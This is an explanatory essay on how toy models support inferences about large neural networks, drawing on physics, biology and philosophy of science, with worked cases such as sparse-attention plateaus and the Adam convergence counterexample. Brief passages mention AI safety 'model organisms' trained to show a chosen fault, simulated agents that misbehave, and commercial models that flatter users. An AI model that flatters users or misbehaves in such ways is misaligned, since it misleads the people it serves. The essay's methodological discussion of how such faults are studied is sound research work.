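# Toy models as stand-ins for large neural networks: how they are built, tested and argued from

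## What a toy model is and how one argues from it

A toy model is a deliberately simplified system that researchers study to learn about a more complicated one. The term comes from physics, where the standard example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each interact only with their nearest neighbours. These interactions are enough to reproduce the abrupt loss of magnetism in materials such as iron above a critical temperature. In research on neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, a toy model might be a network with a thousand adjustable numbers, an invented task with eight examples, or a network of that size trained on such a task. The target is the system the researcher ultimately wants to understand, which here is a large network trained on realistic data.

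Toy models stand in for very large networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe modern systems with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on trillions of pieces of text, and consider it all but hopeless to track the parameters one by one. A researcher can follow a toy model in full and sometimes solve it with pencil and paper. The hard part is using what happened in the toy model to support a claim about the large network.

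### The ingredients of deep learning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The units that hold the intermediate values are called neurons, and the values are called activations. We write the network as f(x; θ), where θ is all the weights.

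The data are pairs (x, y) of inputs and desired outputs. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones; a common choice is the mean of the squared errors. Training means lowering the loss by gradient descent, which repeats one small update many thousands of times:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η controls the size of that step. In practice, each update uses only a small random batch of the data (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), and large models are mostly trained with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight separately.

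Initialization and weight decay also matter a great deal, though they look like details. Initialization sets the weights before the first update, normally by drawing them at random from a bell curve centered on zero. The width of that curve can change what kind of solution training reaches. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up.

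Training error is the error on the examples used in training, and test error is the error on new examples. A network that has memorized its training examples has low training error but high test error, while one that generalizes has low error on both.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words). Its characteristic component is the attention layer. For each position, this layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions, using weights that depend on the text. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel within a layer.

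A toy model can be small enough to describe completely in a few sentences. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes one with eight data points, each standing for a living thing in a small family tree (plant or animal, mammal or bird), and fifteen output features to predict. The network has two layers of weights, 1,150 weights in total, with fifty neurons between the layers and no nonlinear operation. The weights start as random draws with a standard deviation of 0.001, the loss is the mean squared error, the learning rate is 0.005, and training runs through the data ten thousand times.

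A deep linear network has no nonlinear operations, so it can compute only linear functions of its input. But its weights multiply one another, which makes their path during training nonlinear. Simon and colleagues list several hallmarks of deep learning that also appear in these networks, including sharp transitions during training and a tendency to learn the strongest patterns in the data first.

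### What counts as a toy

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, give three features of a toy model. It is strongly idealized, leaving out or distorting known features of its target; it is extremely simple, representing only a few causal factors; and it refers to some phenomenon in the world. They call the concept vague, with a continuum from toys to realistic models, and concede that toy models are literally false of their targets. *Models in Science*, Frigg and Hartmann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that toy models usually predict poorly and seem to serve other purposes.

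*Emergence* (2025) gives a physicist's view that a toy model should be as simple as possible while still capturing the essential details. This is good advice but hard to follow, because researchers often build a toy model to find out which details are essential.

Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, points out that a physicist's model has to explain data from nature, which nobody can redesign. In deep learning, the researcher can redesign the data as freely as the network, and can change either one alone. Liu writes this as "Model = Network + Data" and gets four regimes, which he calls zones.

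| Zone | Network | Data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple | simple | a single attention layer on an invented regression task |
| 2 | complex | simple | Zeyuan Zhu's "Physics of LLMs", which pairs real language models with controlled, artificial tasks |
| 3 | simple | complex | fitting a network with a built-in symmetry to observed data, to test whether the data have that symmetry |
| 4 | complex | complex | mainstream modern AI |

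Liu counts everything outside Zone 4 as a toy model. This is broader than the philosophers' standard, since it includes a full language model trained on an artificial task, where the task is simple but the model is not. The broader usage is still more convenient for deep learning. A result can fail to carry over because of the network or the data, and a researcher who has simplified only one of them has fewer possible causes to check. Liu advises interpolating between toy and target by changing one feature at a time.

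His Zone 3 example fits less well, because there the researcher uses the network to learn about the data. In this report, a toy model is a setting in which someone has deliberately simplified the network, the data or both to learn about larger networks. A simple network on realistic data can qualify, provided the researcher hopes to understand the larger network.

### The argument in five steps

Researchers seldom write out the inference from toy to target. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

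1. The toy shows a result R.
2. In the toy, R comes from a feature F.
3. The target has F.
4. Nothing else in the target blocks R.
5. So the target shows R, and for the same reason.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) show each step in *The emergence of sparse attention*, which is also Liu's example for Zone 1. They wanted to know why language models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly during training. They suspected that the cause was sparse attention, in which an attention layer concentrates on a few relevant tokens and ignores the rest.

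The toy model receives a sequence of T random vectors, each with d components, and the correct answer depends only on the last vector. The model must therefore learn to attend to the last position and to apply the right matrix to the vector there. During training, the loss barely moves for a long time, then drops sharply.

They supported step 2 with a derivation. Under mild assumptions, the training process reduces to two numbers, one for how well the matrix matches the correct matrix and one for how strongly attention favours the last position. Both start at zero. At that point attention is spread evenly, so the relevant vector contributes only a fraction 1/T of what the matrix receives, and the matrix improves slowly. Attention gets no learning signal until the matrix has improved somewhat. After that, each speeds up the other, and the loss falls abruptly. The derived plateau length is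 roughly T√d, up to a logarithmic factor, and the simulations agreed closely. So F is this mutual dependence, starting from evenly spread attention.

Step 3 is plausible for real transformers. Their attention typically starts close to uniform, and some of the abilities that appear suddenly, such as the recall of facts, rely on sparse attention. To probe step 4, Zucchet and colleagues trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads, using Adam, on a somewhat more realistic version of the task. The sharp drop remained, longer sequences still delayed it, and repeating the relevant token within the sequence still brought it forward. But doubling d lengthens the plateau by a factor of about 1.4 in the toy, compared with about 2.4 under the power law they fitted to the transformer.

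The argument succeeded if R is "a plateau and then a sudden drop, later for longer sequences", but not if R is "a plateau of length T√d". A two-layer transformer without layer normalization (a standard component, which they removed to make the task harder) is itself very different from a commercial language model, so step 4 remains open for that target.

### Where the argument breaks

If step 1 fails, R was never a stable property of the toy model. It may have depended on one lucky random initialization or on how it was measured. If step 2 fails, the result is real but the researcher has credited the wrong cause. Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, complains that researchers move on once a toy model gives the desired positive result, a habit that encourages both mistakes.

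Step 2 requires F to be enough to produce R when nothing gets in the way. If removing F from the toy makes R disappear, that shows only that R needs F. If R also depends on some peculiarity of the toy, such as very small initial weights, then finding F in the target doesn't show that R occurs there.

The best-known failure at step 3 concerns linearized networks. Here the theorist replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

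f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

Training then becomes a version of linear regression with an exact solution. Sufficiently wide networks behave this way under a common choice of initial scale. The solution depends on the weights hardly changing, which keeps the network's internal representation of its inputs fixed. Practical networks change their internal representations as they train, which researchers call feature learning. Simon and colleagues accordingly report that linearized models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

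Even so, step 3 can hold in part. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes a test by Lee and colleagues, who compared full training with the linearized prediction for several image-recognition networks on real photographs. The networks had F early in training, when the two results agreed, more closely for wider networks. The results diverged as the networks' internal representations changed.

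At step 4 the target has F, but something absent from the toy works against R. Zucchet and colleagues found that showing the toy one token unusually often across many training examples shortened the plateau, even when they measured performance on unrepeated data. In the toy, this repetition cannot distort the final solution. In more realistic architectures, repetition still speeds up learning, but it also leads to overfitting, where the network fits the repeated material at the expense of everything else. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the toy that repetition does no harm to the final solution in those architectures.

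Step 5 can fail even if all the others hold, because something else in the target may be producing R. It is also hard to choose between toys that produce the same R from different features. For example, the error of large networks falls as a power law in their size, their data and the computation spent on training them. Simon and colleagues list rival explanations: the dimensionality of the data, the way networks pack many features into few neurons, and power laws already latent in the task. These all predict a power law, so observing one in a language model does not show which explanation is right. The measured exponents might, but no theory can yet robustly predict them in advance across realistic settings.

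A broken argument is not evidence against R, either, because the target may lack F and still show R. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, goes further and holds that a phenomenon in small models may expand in large ones, shrink, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same underlying cause. He is betting on expansion and transformation. Transformation is a reasonable possibility, but it can also be used to excuse a failed prediction. Unless the researcher says beforehand what the phenomenon should turn into, almost anything in the large model could count as the transformed version.

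### A target open to experiment

Biologists who use mice as a model organism for humans cannot freely repeat their experiments on people, and physicists who use an ultracold gas as a stand-in for a black hole have no access to the black hole. Both therefore rely largely on background knowledge for steps 3 and 4. Deep learning researchers can often examine the large network directly.

Simon and colleagues stress how unusual it is to be able to inspect an object of study as fully as a neural network. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and anyone running the training can record every weight, activation and gradient, then run it again with one thing altered. A toy model can therefore supply a prediction that somebody checks in the large network, so the conclusion doesn't have to rest on the toy model alone. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes this kind of test, in which an idea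 from a simplified setting should yield a "signature", a measurable pattern that ought to appear in a modern model if the idea is right, and the experiment should look for that pattern.

Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to understanding neural networks is complexity rather than opacity. Researchers can read every weight without knowing what the weights jointly compute, and they can inspect every training example, but no one has yet found a simple description of natural data. Liu is more optimistic. He argues that because a neural network is a closed system that people built, small-scale mechanisms must in principle be able to explain its large-scale behaviour. That seems right about the neurons inside a given large network, but it does not follow that a different and much smaller network contains the same mechanisms, as an argument from a toy model requires.

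The other obstacle is cost. It is easy to train a network with 1,150 weights a hundred times from different initializations, but doing the same with a frontier model is far too expensive. Liu concedes that academic groups cannot afford to train the largest models even once, and he asks the companies that train them to release the models, or at least to report what they observe in them. Researchers outside those companies who want to check step 3 or step 4 by retraining usually have to use a network of intermediate size. They must then still infer from that network to the largest models, though the difference in size is smaller.

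## What could justify an inference from a stand-in to its target

To infer something about a target from a toy model, researchers need reasons to believe that the target has the feature that produced the toy's result, and that nothing else in the target prevents that result. Studying the toy alone cannot provide these reasons. Biologists who study flies to learn about humans have the same problem, and they usually appeal to common descent. Physicists can sometimes prove that the differences between a crude model and a real fluid don't affect the behaviour in question. Deep learning researchers have borrowed the terms "model organism" from biology and "universality" from physics, but it is less clear that the arguments behind those terms apply to neural networks.

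### Common descent

Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, describe model organisms as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the findings will apply to other organisms, especially humans. Because related species inherited many of their genes and developmental mechanisms from the same ancestors, a finding in one has a fair chance of holding in the others. The chance varies by finding, and Ankeny and Leonelli say that each extension of a finding to other organisms needs its own empirical justification.

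They distinguish a model organism's representational scope, the range of species to which its results extend, from its representational target, the set of phenomena it can stand for. "Target" here therefore means a phenomenon, not a whole system. The toy model of sparse attention by Zucchet and colleagues has a narrow target, a plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop. Its scope could still be wide, because it could include every network that has to learn sparse attention after starting with attention spread evenly. So the toy's being unlike a language model in most respects is not an objection to it.

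The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a related distinction, drawn by the biologist Jessica Bolker, between surrogates and exemplars. A surrogate substitutes for a specific target and has to respond to interventions as that target would, as when a mouse receives an experimental drug in place of a patient. An exemplar stands for a whole class. Biologists often treat the zebrafish embryo, for example, as an exemplar of how vertebrates develop. A surrogate has to match its target only in the processes that bear on the study, but anyone who uses an exemplar has to defend a generalization about an entire lineage.

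Laboratories also standardize their organisms. The Wistar Institute began doing so with rats in 1906, and the low variability made results easier to reproduce elsewhere. Stock centres now supply the strains, and each new experiment can draw on decades of earlier ones. These practices help biologists establish what happens in the rat, but they don't make the rat more like a human. They can even make it a worse guide to humans. Some researchers now re-expose laboratory mice to microbes because they think overly controlled animals are less informative about patients.

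Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that a laboratory fly is a specimen, a sample from the class the biologist wants to know about. Their example is the colossal squid. Nobody has been able to measure its metabolism in a live animal, so biologists estimated it from smaller squid in the same family. If the smaller species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid probably kept it.

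A specimen can also support a generalization without an appeal to ancestry. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how sodium and potassium flowing through the cell membrane produce a nerve impulse, mostly by studying the giant nerve fibre of a common squid. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and several other organisms, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the mechanism might be the same in those organisms. Levy and Currie call this circumstantial evidence. A coarse similarity across many cases makes it reasonable to extend a detailed result from one case to the rest.

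They contrast both patterns with theoretical modelling, and their example is Vito Volterra's work on fish in the Adriatic. Fishing nearly stopped there during the First World War, and the proportion of predators rose. Volterra wrote equations for the number of prey, V, and of predators, P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a the rate of capture, b the rate at which eaten prey become new predators, and m the death rate of predators. The prey population oscillates around the average V = m/(ab), and the predator population around P = r/a. Fishing that removes a fraction f of both populations per unit of time turns r into r − f and m into m + f, so it raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. Stopping fishing has the opposite effect, as in the Adriatic.

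Because these equations have no origin in common with real fish, Volterra had to argue from a shared feature. In both the sea and the equations, more predators slow the growth of the prey population, and more prey speed the growth of the predator population. Levy and Currie take this explicit matching of features, which a biologist arguing from shared ancestry can skip, to be what distinguishes a theoretical model.

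*Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* (Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, 2026) describes organisms as material carriers of models. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this view, the biologist picks out and interprets certain parts or mechanisms of a mouse, and only those interpreted parts are the model. One mouse can carry many models. The same description suits a toy network. In the sparse-attention case, the model itself is the pair of numbers in the derivation, and the rest of the network only carries it.

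### The extrapolator's circle

All of this assumes that one can tell a good stand-in from a bad one. To know that rats are a good stand-in for humans in a cancer study, one has to know that the substance being tested acts the same way in both. But someone who already knew how it acts in humans wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, and Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. Assuming similarity until somebody finds a difference doesn't help, because, as Trott points out, that rule makes extrapolation easiest where people know least.

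Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher first works out the causal chain in the stand-in, then identifies the stages where the target is likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome, and compares the stand-in and target only at those stages. If any difference at an early stage would necessarily show up at a later one, the researcher only needs to check the later one.

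Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. In humans, exposure correlated with cancer, but a trial would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The poison also binds to DNA in rat liver cells, which have unusually many mutations of one particular type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in human cells in a dish. They could therefore conclude that the rat was the better stand-in without knowing every step by which the poison causes cancer in humans.

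The comparison can miss a relevant difference. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* discusses the drug TGN1412, which activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The outer part of this receptor, where the drug binds, has the same sequence in humans and in the monkeys used for testing. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had proved harmless in the monkeys and had a catastrophic immune reaction. The suggested explanation is that humans have the mechanism found in the monkeys but also a second one that nobody had compared, because the human cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor and the equivalent monkey cells lack it.

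The same paper describes the opposite error in tests of the first statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug had almost no effect in rats, and the company developing it nearly dropped it. Akira Endo and his collaborators then found that the rat liver responds by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks, which cancels the effect. The drug worked in dogs and monkeys.

With neural networks, the circle is largely a problem of compute, and comparing one stage of a large network takes much less compute than retraining it. A researcher following up the sparse-attention toy could use copies of a large network saved at several points in training to check whether attention starts out even and then concentrates on the relevant tokens just as the loss drops. The loss curve alone would be a poor stage to compare, because many mechanisms can produce a sudden drop.

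Levy and Currie would add that once researchers check a finding directly in the target, it no longer depends on the stand-in, which only guided the search. That is true, but it is hardly a criticism when researchers can inspect the target.

### Details that drop out

Physicists sometimes model a fluid as a lattice gas, a set of point particles on a hexagonal grid. At each tick, every particle moves to the next point in one of six directions, and particles that meet with zero total momentum turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids are very different, but the average behavior of many such particles reproduces much of how real fluids flow, including the parabolic profile of flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

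Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, use this case to argue that such models explain real systems because there is a separate account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, not because the models and systems have features in common. That account has to show why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the remaining details make no difference, and why such different systems share those features.

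Renormalization can supply the answers. It replaces each small block of a system with an average, which gives a coarser system with fewer parts, and then repeats the procedure. Differences in detail shrink along the way, and systems that end at the same fixed point (a description that further averaging leaves unchanged) form a universality class. For fluids, the features that survive are local interactions, conservation of quantities such as momentum, and certain symmetries, all of which the lattice gas has.

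Sums of random numbers show the same process in a few lines. Take independent draws X from some distribution with mean zero, and replace each pair of draws by (X₁ + X₂)/√2. The shape of a distribution can be summarized by numbers called cumulants: κ₂ is the variance, κ₃ measures lopsidedness, κ₄ the weight of the tails, and so on. Cumulants of independent draws add, and dividing by √2 divides the k-th one by 2^(k/2), so each round gives

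κ_k → 2^(1 − k/2) κ_k

The variance stays the same, while κ₄ halves. After ten rounds κ₄ is about a thousandth of its original size, and every higher cumulant has shrunk further. The distribution approaches a bell curve, whose only nonzero cumulant here is the variance. This justifies replacing a complicated distribution with a coin toss, because the sums will have nearly the same distribution. The derivation assumes independent draws and finite cumulants, so it guarantees this only when both conditions hold.

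Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that minimal models often distort the important causes too. He is objecting to the view that they keep the important causes and distort only the rest, which is roughly one of the three kinds of idealization that Michael Weisberg distinguishes. For example, physicists explain the sharp transition between liquid and gas by letting the number of particles go to infinity. Every real fluid is finite, but the mathematics gives no truly sharp transition without that step. Rice concludes that universality connects such a model to its target, because nobody can divide the model into a true part and a harmlessly false one.

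Marc Lange denies that this account explains what Batterman and Rice want it to. In *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015), he points out that the model and the fluid are two members of one class. If membership lets the lattice gas explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the lattice gas, and no physicist reasons that way. He adds that ending at the same fixed point looks like a common feature, so the account may be an instance of the kind of view it was meant to replace. He also doubts that an explanation that cites a shared symmetry is incomplete just because it doesn't say where the symmetry came from.

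McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that what needs explaining is a pattern across many systems. Neither the model nor any single fluid explains the other, so the question of which has priority doesn't arise. This seems a good answer to the first objection. The second objection matters less for an inference from toy to target than for a theory of explanation, because even if the shared fixed point counts as a common feature, the proof that the other details are irrelevant still shows that nothing in the target blocks the result. McKenna also concedes that without such a proof, the match between lattice gas and fluid could be a coincidence. Povich goes further in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018), arguing that renormalization alone cannot answer the three questions.

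### Whether a toy has to represent anything

In an account summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Roman Frigg and James Nguyen propose that a model denotes a target and displays certain features, and that a key translates those features into claims about the target. A map's scale is one such key. In *It's not a game* (2019), Nguyen argues that with a suitable key, a toy model can represent its target accurately without being similar to it. The toy model gives up precision in exchange for generality.

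Whether a toy model counts as accurate depends on the key. The sparse-attention toy is accurate under a key that carries over only the trend with sequence length, but inaccurate under one that carries over the exact formula. Someone could always choose the key afterwards to fit whatever the large network turned out to do. Lorenzo Sartori's version of the account, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, helps because it lets only a key that maps particular properties support a claim of accuracy, and it requires the user to justify that key case by case. The possible sources of that justification are the ones already described.

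Luczak argues in *Talk about toy models* (2017) that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. His main example is the Kac ring, in which N balls, each black or white, sit on a circle and some of the links between neighbouring places are marked. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marked link. The rule is reversible, and after 2N steps every ball has crossed every marked link twice and has its original colour back. Yet the ring seems to settle permanently into an even mixture if the balls about to cross marked links always have the same colour proportions as the whole ring. In that case, if a fraction μ of the links is marked, the difference between the black and white shares is multiplied by 1 − 2μ at each step.

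The ring of balls shows that reversible rules can produce what looks like a one-way process, whether or not a gas resembles the ring. Similarly, deep linear networks show sharp transitions during training, so a sharp transition does not require nonlinear neurons. One counterexample is enough to establish this, whatever large language models are like. Luczak is right about such uses. But when a researcher uses a toy model to predict something about a particular large network, the toy has to represent that network in some way, and Nguyen's question about the key applies again.

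### Ancestry among networks

Levy and Currie consider inference from ancestry peculiar to biology. AI safety researchers call a language model trained to show a chosen fault a "model organism", but the name doesn't justify the same inference. Fine-tuned networks do come close. Developers often fine-tune an existing network, meaning they continue training it for a new purpose. The new network starts from the old one's weights and usually keeps much of what the old one had learned. Two networks fine-tuned from the same original are therefore related in something like the biologist's sense, and a mechanism found in one is probably in the other.

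Networks trained separately from random weights inherit nothing of this kind. They may share an architecture, an optimizer such as Adam, and much of their training text, and these shared factors can partly substitute for common ancestry. But features that both networks learn are more like the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately, than like traits inherited from a common ancestor. Separately evolved traits tend to vary more because no ancestral form constrains them, and it is unclear how tightly a shared architecture constrains what a network learns.

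The inference also depends on which causes the toy shares with its target. A shared architecture and optimizer give some reason to expect similar behaviour during training. Expecting the two to learn the same content requires similar data, which a toy trained on an invented task lacks. The sparse-attention toy is therefore better evidence about why learning stalls than about what a language model ends up learning.

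Levy and Currie note that genes pass between bacterial lineages, which blurs the lines of descent. Developers likewise copy one another's techniques and train models on text that other models produced. A similarity between two commercial models may come from this borrowing, in which case it is poor evidence about a small network built without it.

A toy network trained on an invented task fits awkwardly into Levy and Currie's scheme. It is a real network trained by gradient descent, and so a specimen of that broad class, but the researcher made up the task much as Volterra made up his equations. Levy and Currie discuss a similar case, in which Michael Wade bred flour beetles under different selection regimes to study selection between groups. Wade did not think the results applied especially to beetles, because he was using the living beetles as a theoretical model. Most toy networks resemble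 Wade's beetles, and their users have to match the toy's features to the target's, as Volterra did with his equations.

Circumstantial evidence is easier to get. If networks of many sizes and designs all show a plateau that lengthens with the sequence, a mechanism worked out in one is a reasonable guess for the rest. Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned the same way from the squid. Researchers can widen the comparison by training more networks, which is far easier than finding another species.

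### Universality among networks

One clear case of universality is a wide network before training. Each neuron adds up many inputs multiplied by independent random weights, so the sum approximately follows a bell curve, whether the weights were drawn from a bell curve or from a flat distribution with the same variance. A theorist can therefore choose whichever distribution is more convenient. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the proof no longer applies. The linearized networks discussed earlier avoid this problem only because their weights change very little during training.

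For trained networks, the evidence is mostly observational. For example, networks of many different architectures commonly develop detectors for edges and patches of colour in their first layer when they learn to recognize photographs. Batterman and Rice would ask why the differences between the architectures don't matter. A plausible answer is that photographs are full of edges, so almost any network that describes them efficiently will start by detecting edges. If the regularity does come from the data, similar representations in large networks are no reason to expect the same ones in a toy model trained on artificial data, and may be a reason to expect different ones.

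Physicists also compare systems by their critical exponents, the powers that govern how quantities change near a transition. This test is stricter than resemblance, and fluids and magnets in the same universality class pass it. The sparse-attention toy and the transformer fail a similar test, because the plateau grows as the 0.5 power of the number of vector components in the toy and as a power of about 1.3 in the transformer. The comparison is loose, since neither plateau is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, but it suggests that some difference in detail between the two systems still affects how the plateau grows. There is no established counterpart of renormalization for identifying such details in large language models.

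### Claims that neither justification covers

Whether a commercial language model will flatter its users probably depends on the text it learned from and on how its developer rewarded its replies. A toy model that never went through this training does not share the relevant history with the commercial model. Universality cannot justify the inference either, because it works by averaging away such details.

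A toy model may also be too small to stand in for its target. The lattice gas resembles a fluid only when there are many particles to average over, and a network with fifty neurons may be too small to show the typical behaviour of its own class. If a mechanism appears only above a certain size, a toy below that size will lack it. We could infer little about the large network from that absence, just as the first statin's failure in rats was poor evidence about its effect in humans.

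## Deciding what the toy model is meant to show

How closely a toy model must resemble its target depends on the claim the researcher makes with it. The Kac ring can serve as a counterexample without resembling any gas, but a physicist who used it to calculate how fast a particular gas mixes would need it to match that gas closely. Researchers make at least five kinds of claim with toy models, and evidence that settles one kind of claim may be useless for another.

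| Claim | What it asserts | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Some system of this kind shows R | One verified case | An error in the case, or proof that it lies outside the stated kind |
| Counterexample | A general claim is false | One case that meets every condition of the claim but not its conclusion | Proof that the case breaks one of the conditions |
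| How-possibly explanation | F could produce R in the target | A toy in which F produces R, and no known reason why the target could not have F | Proof that something else produces R in the toy, or that the target cannot have F |
| How-actually explanation | F does produce R in the target | Evidence of F in the target, and of R changing as expected when someone alters F there | Absence of F from the target, or an R that does not depend on it |
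| Quantitative prediction | R has a certain size in the target | A measurement in the target that agrees with a figure fixed beforehand | A measurement outside the stated margin of error |

Existence proofs and counterexamples have the same logical form, since one network that shows a given behavior contradicts the claim that no network does. But a counterexample is meant to refute a particular generalization and must satisfy all its conditions. For example, the proof that a network with a single layer of weights cannot compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) refuted the idea that such networks can learn any classification. In AI safety, simulated agents that misbehave in very simple worlds often serve as existence proofs.

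A correct prediction can come from a wrong explanation, as the rival accounts of power laws in large networks show. The same toy can also do well on one claim and badly on another. The sparse-attention toy, for example, gives a good how-possibly explanation of sudden learning but a poor quantitative prediction of the plateau's length.

### Embedded and autonomous toy models

Reutlinger and colleagues hold that a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model if the model explains it and the scientist can grasp the model. The understanding is how-actually if the model's assumptions, suitably interpreted, are at least approximately true of the target. It is how-possibly if the model only identifies factors that could have produced the phenomenon. The kind of understanding a toy model provides depends partly on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed general theory.

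They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of such a theory. Their example is a model of the Sun with a single planet, which follows an elliptical orbit under Newtonian mechanics. The model leaves out the other planets and the moons, but we can use the theory to add them back and calculate how much the orbit changes. This justifies treating the simple model as approximately true, so it can provide how-actually understanding.

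An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours start at random places on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds, the grid separates into single-colour blocks. The agents have no income or education, and no general theory predicts what adding these would do.

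One can also defend a false assumption by arguing that the omitted factor makes no difference, or that the model describes how the target would behave if nothing interfered. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that either defence works for Schelling's model, because income may well affect where people live, and nobody has a law for combining its effect with the effect the model describes. They conclude that the model provides how-possibly understanding of segregation in a city such as Chicago, but they do not claim that autonomous models can never do better.

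Most toy networks are closer to Schelling's grid than to the Sun and its planet. The equations of gradient descent resemble a framework theory in that they hold exactly in both the toy and the target, but they can seldom be solved for a large network. A closer comparison is the MIT bag model in particle physics, which Reutlinger and colleagues place between their main cases. It treats a particle such as the proton as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. The model was inspired by quantum chromodynamics, the underlying theory, which is extremely hard to solve at low energies, so physicists justify the model with an informal story that connects it to the theory. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such a model provides.

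### Whether how-possibly explanations are too cheap

An inventive researcher can find a possible mechanism for almost anything. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientific understanding requires more than an intelligible story, since astrology is intelligible too. Reutlinger and colleagues read them as dismissing how-possibly understanding for this reason, and reply that it has three legitimate uses.

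A toy model can show what is possible. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise among agents who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, so nobody can infer strongly racist attitudes from segregation alone. A model that shows how something could happen can also lead to a better model. In one toy economy, pairs of agents repeatedly pool all their money and split it at random, which reproduces some features of real income distributions. A later version lets the agents save part of their money and fits the data more accurately. Toy models are also useful for teaching, because students can practise on a simple model before they handle a complicated one.

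I think the reply succeeds for the first use, provided that somebody believed the phenomenon was impossible without the factor the toy leaves out. The second use is useful only once the better model arrives, and the third gives no evidence about the target. A how-possibly explanation does indeed have little value if everybody already thought the phenomenon possible and several rivals explain it equally well. It becomes more valuable if the researcher derives a consequence from it that the rivals do not share.

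### A counterexample: Adam on a three-step problem

For a single weight x with gradient g(t) at step t, the optimizer Adam computes

m(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

x(t+1) = x(t) − α(t) m(t)/√v(t)

Here m is a running average of the gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and α(t) is a step size that shrinks slowly. The user chooses the hyperparameters β₁ and β₂, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much weight the two averages give to older gradients. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam, also offered a proof that it converges on convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. More exactly, they claimed that its average regret goes to zero, where regret is the total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed x.

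Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, refuted this with a problem that has one weight, x, confined to values from −1 to 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C greater than 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x. Since C − 2 is positive, the best fixed value of x is −1.

Plain gradient descent finds it. If C = 3, the gradients over one cycle are 3, −1 and −1, so x moves three units to the left and two to the right, in units of the step size. Adam instead divides each gradient by √v. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 for C = 3, so v follows the latest gradient closely. Once v has settled into a cycle, the moves are:

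| Step in the cycle | Gradient | √v | Move, in units of α(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The large gradient raises v in the same step that uses it, so it moves x hardly further than a small gradient does. Each large gradient is matched by two small ones, and the net move is about 0.68 to the right. Adam therefore drifts to x = +1, the worst point in the interval. The loss over each cycle there is C − 2 rather than −(C − 2), so the regret grows by 2C − 4 every three steps and its average never goes to zero.

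The same thing happens for every C above 2. The move to the left is at most α(t)/√(1 − β₂). After the large gradient, β₂v contributes at most β₂C² to the next average, which equals 1 − β₂ for this choice of β₂. So v is at most 2(1 − β₂) at the two small steps, and each moves x to the right by at least α(t)/√(2(1 − β₂)). Ignoring the decrease in α(t), the two moves to the right total at least √2 times the largest possible move to the left, and α(t) shrinks too slowly to make up the difference.

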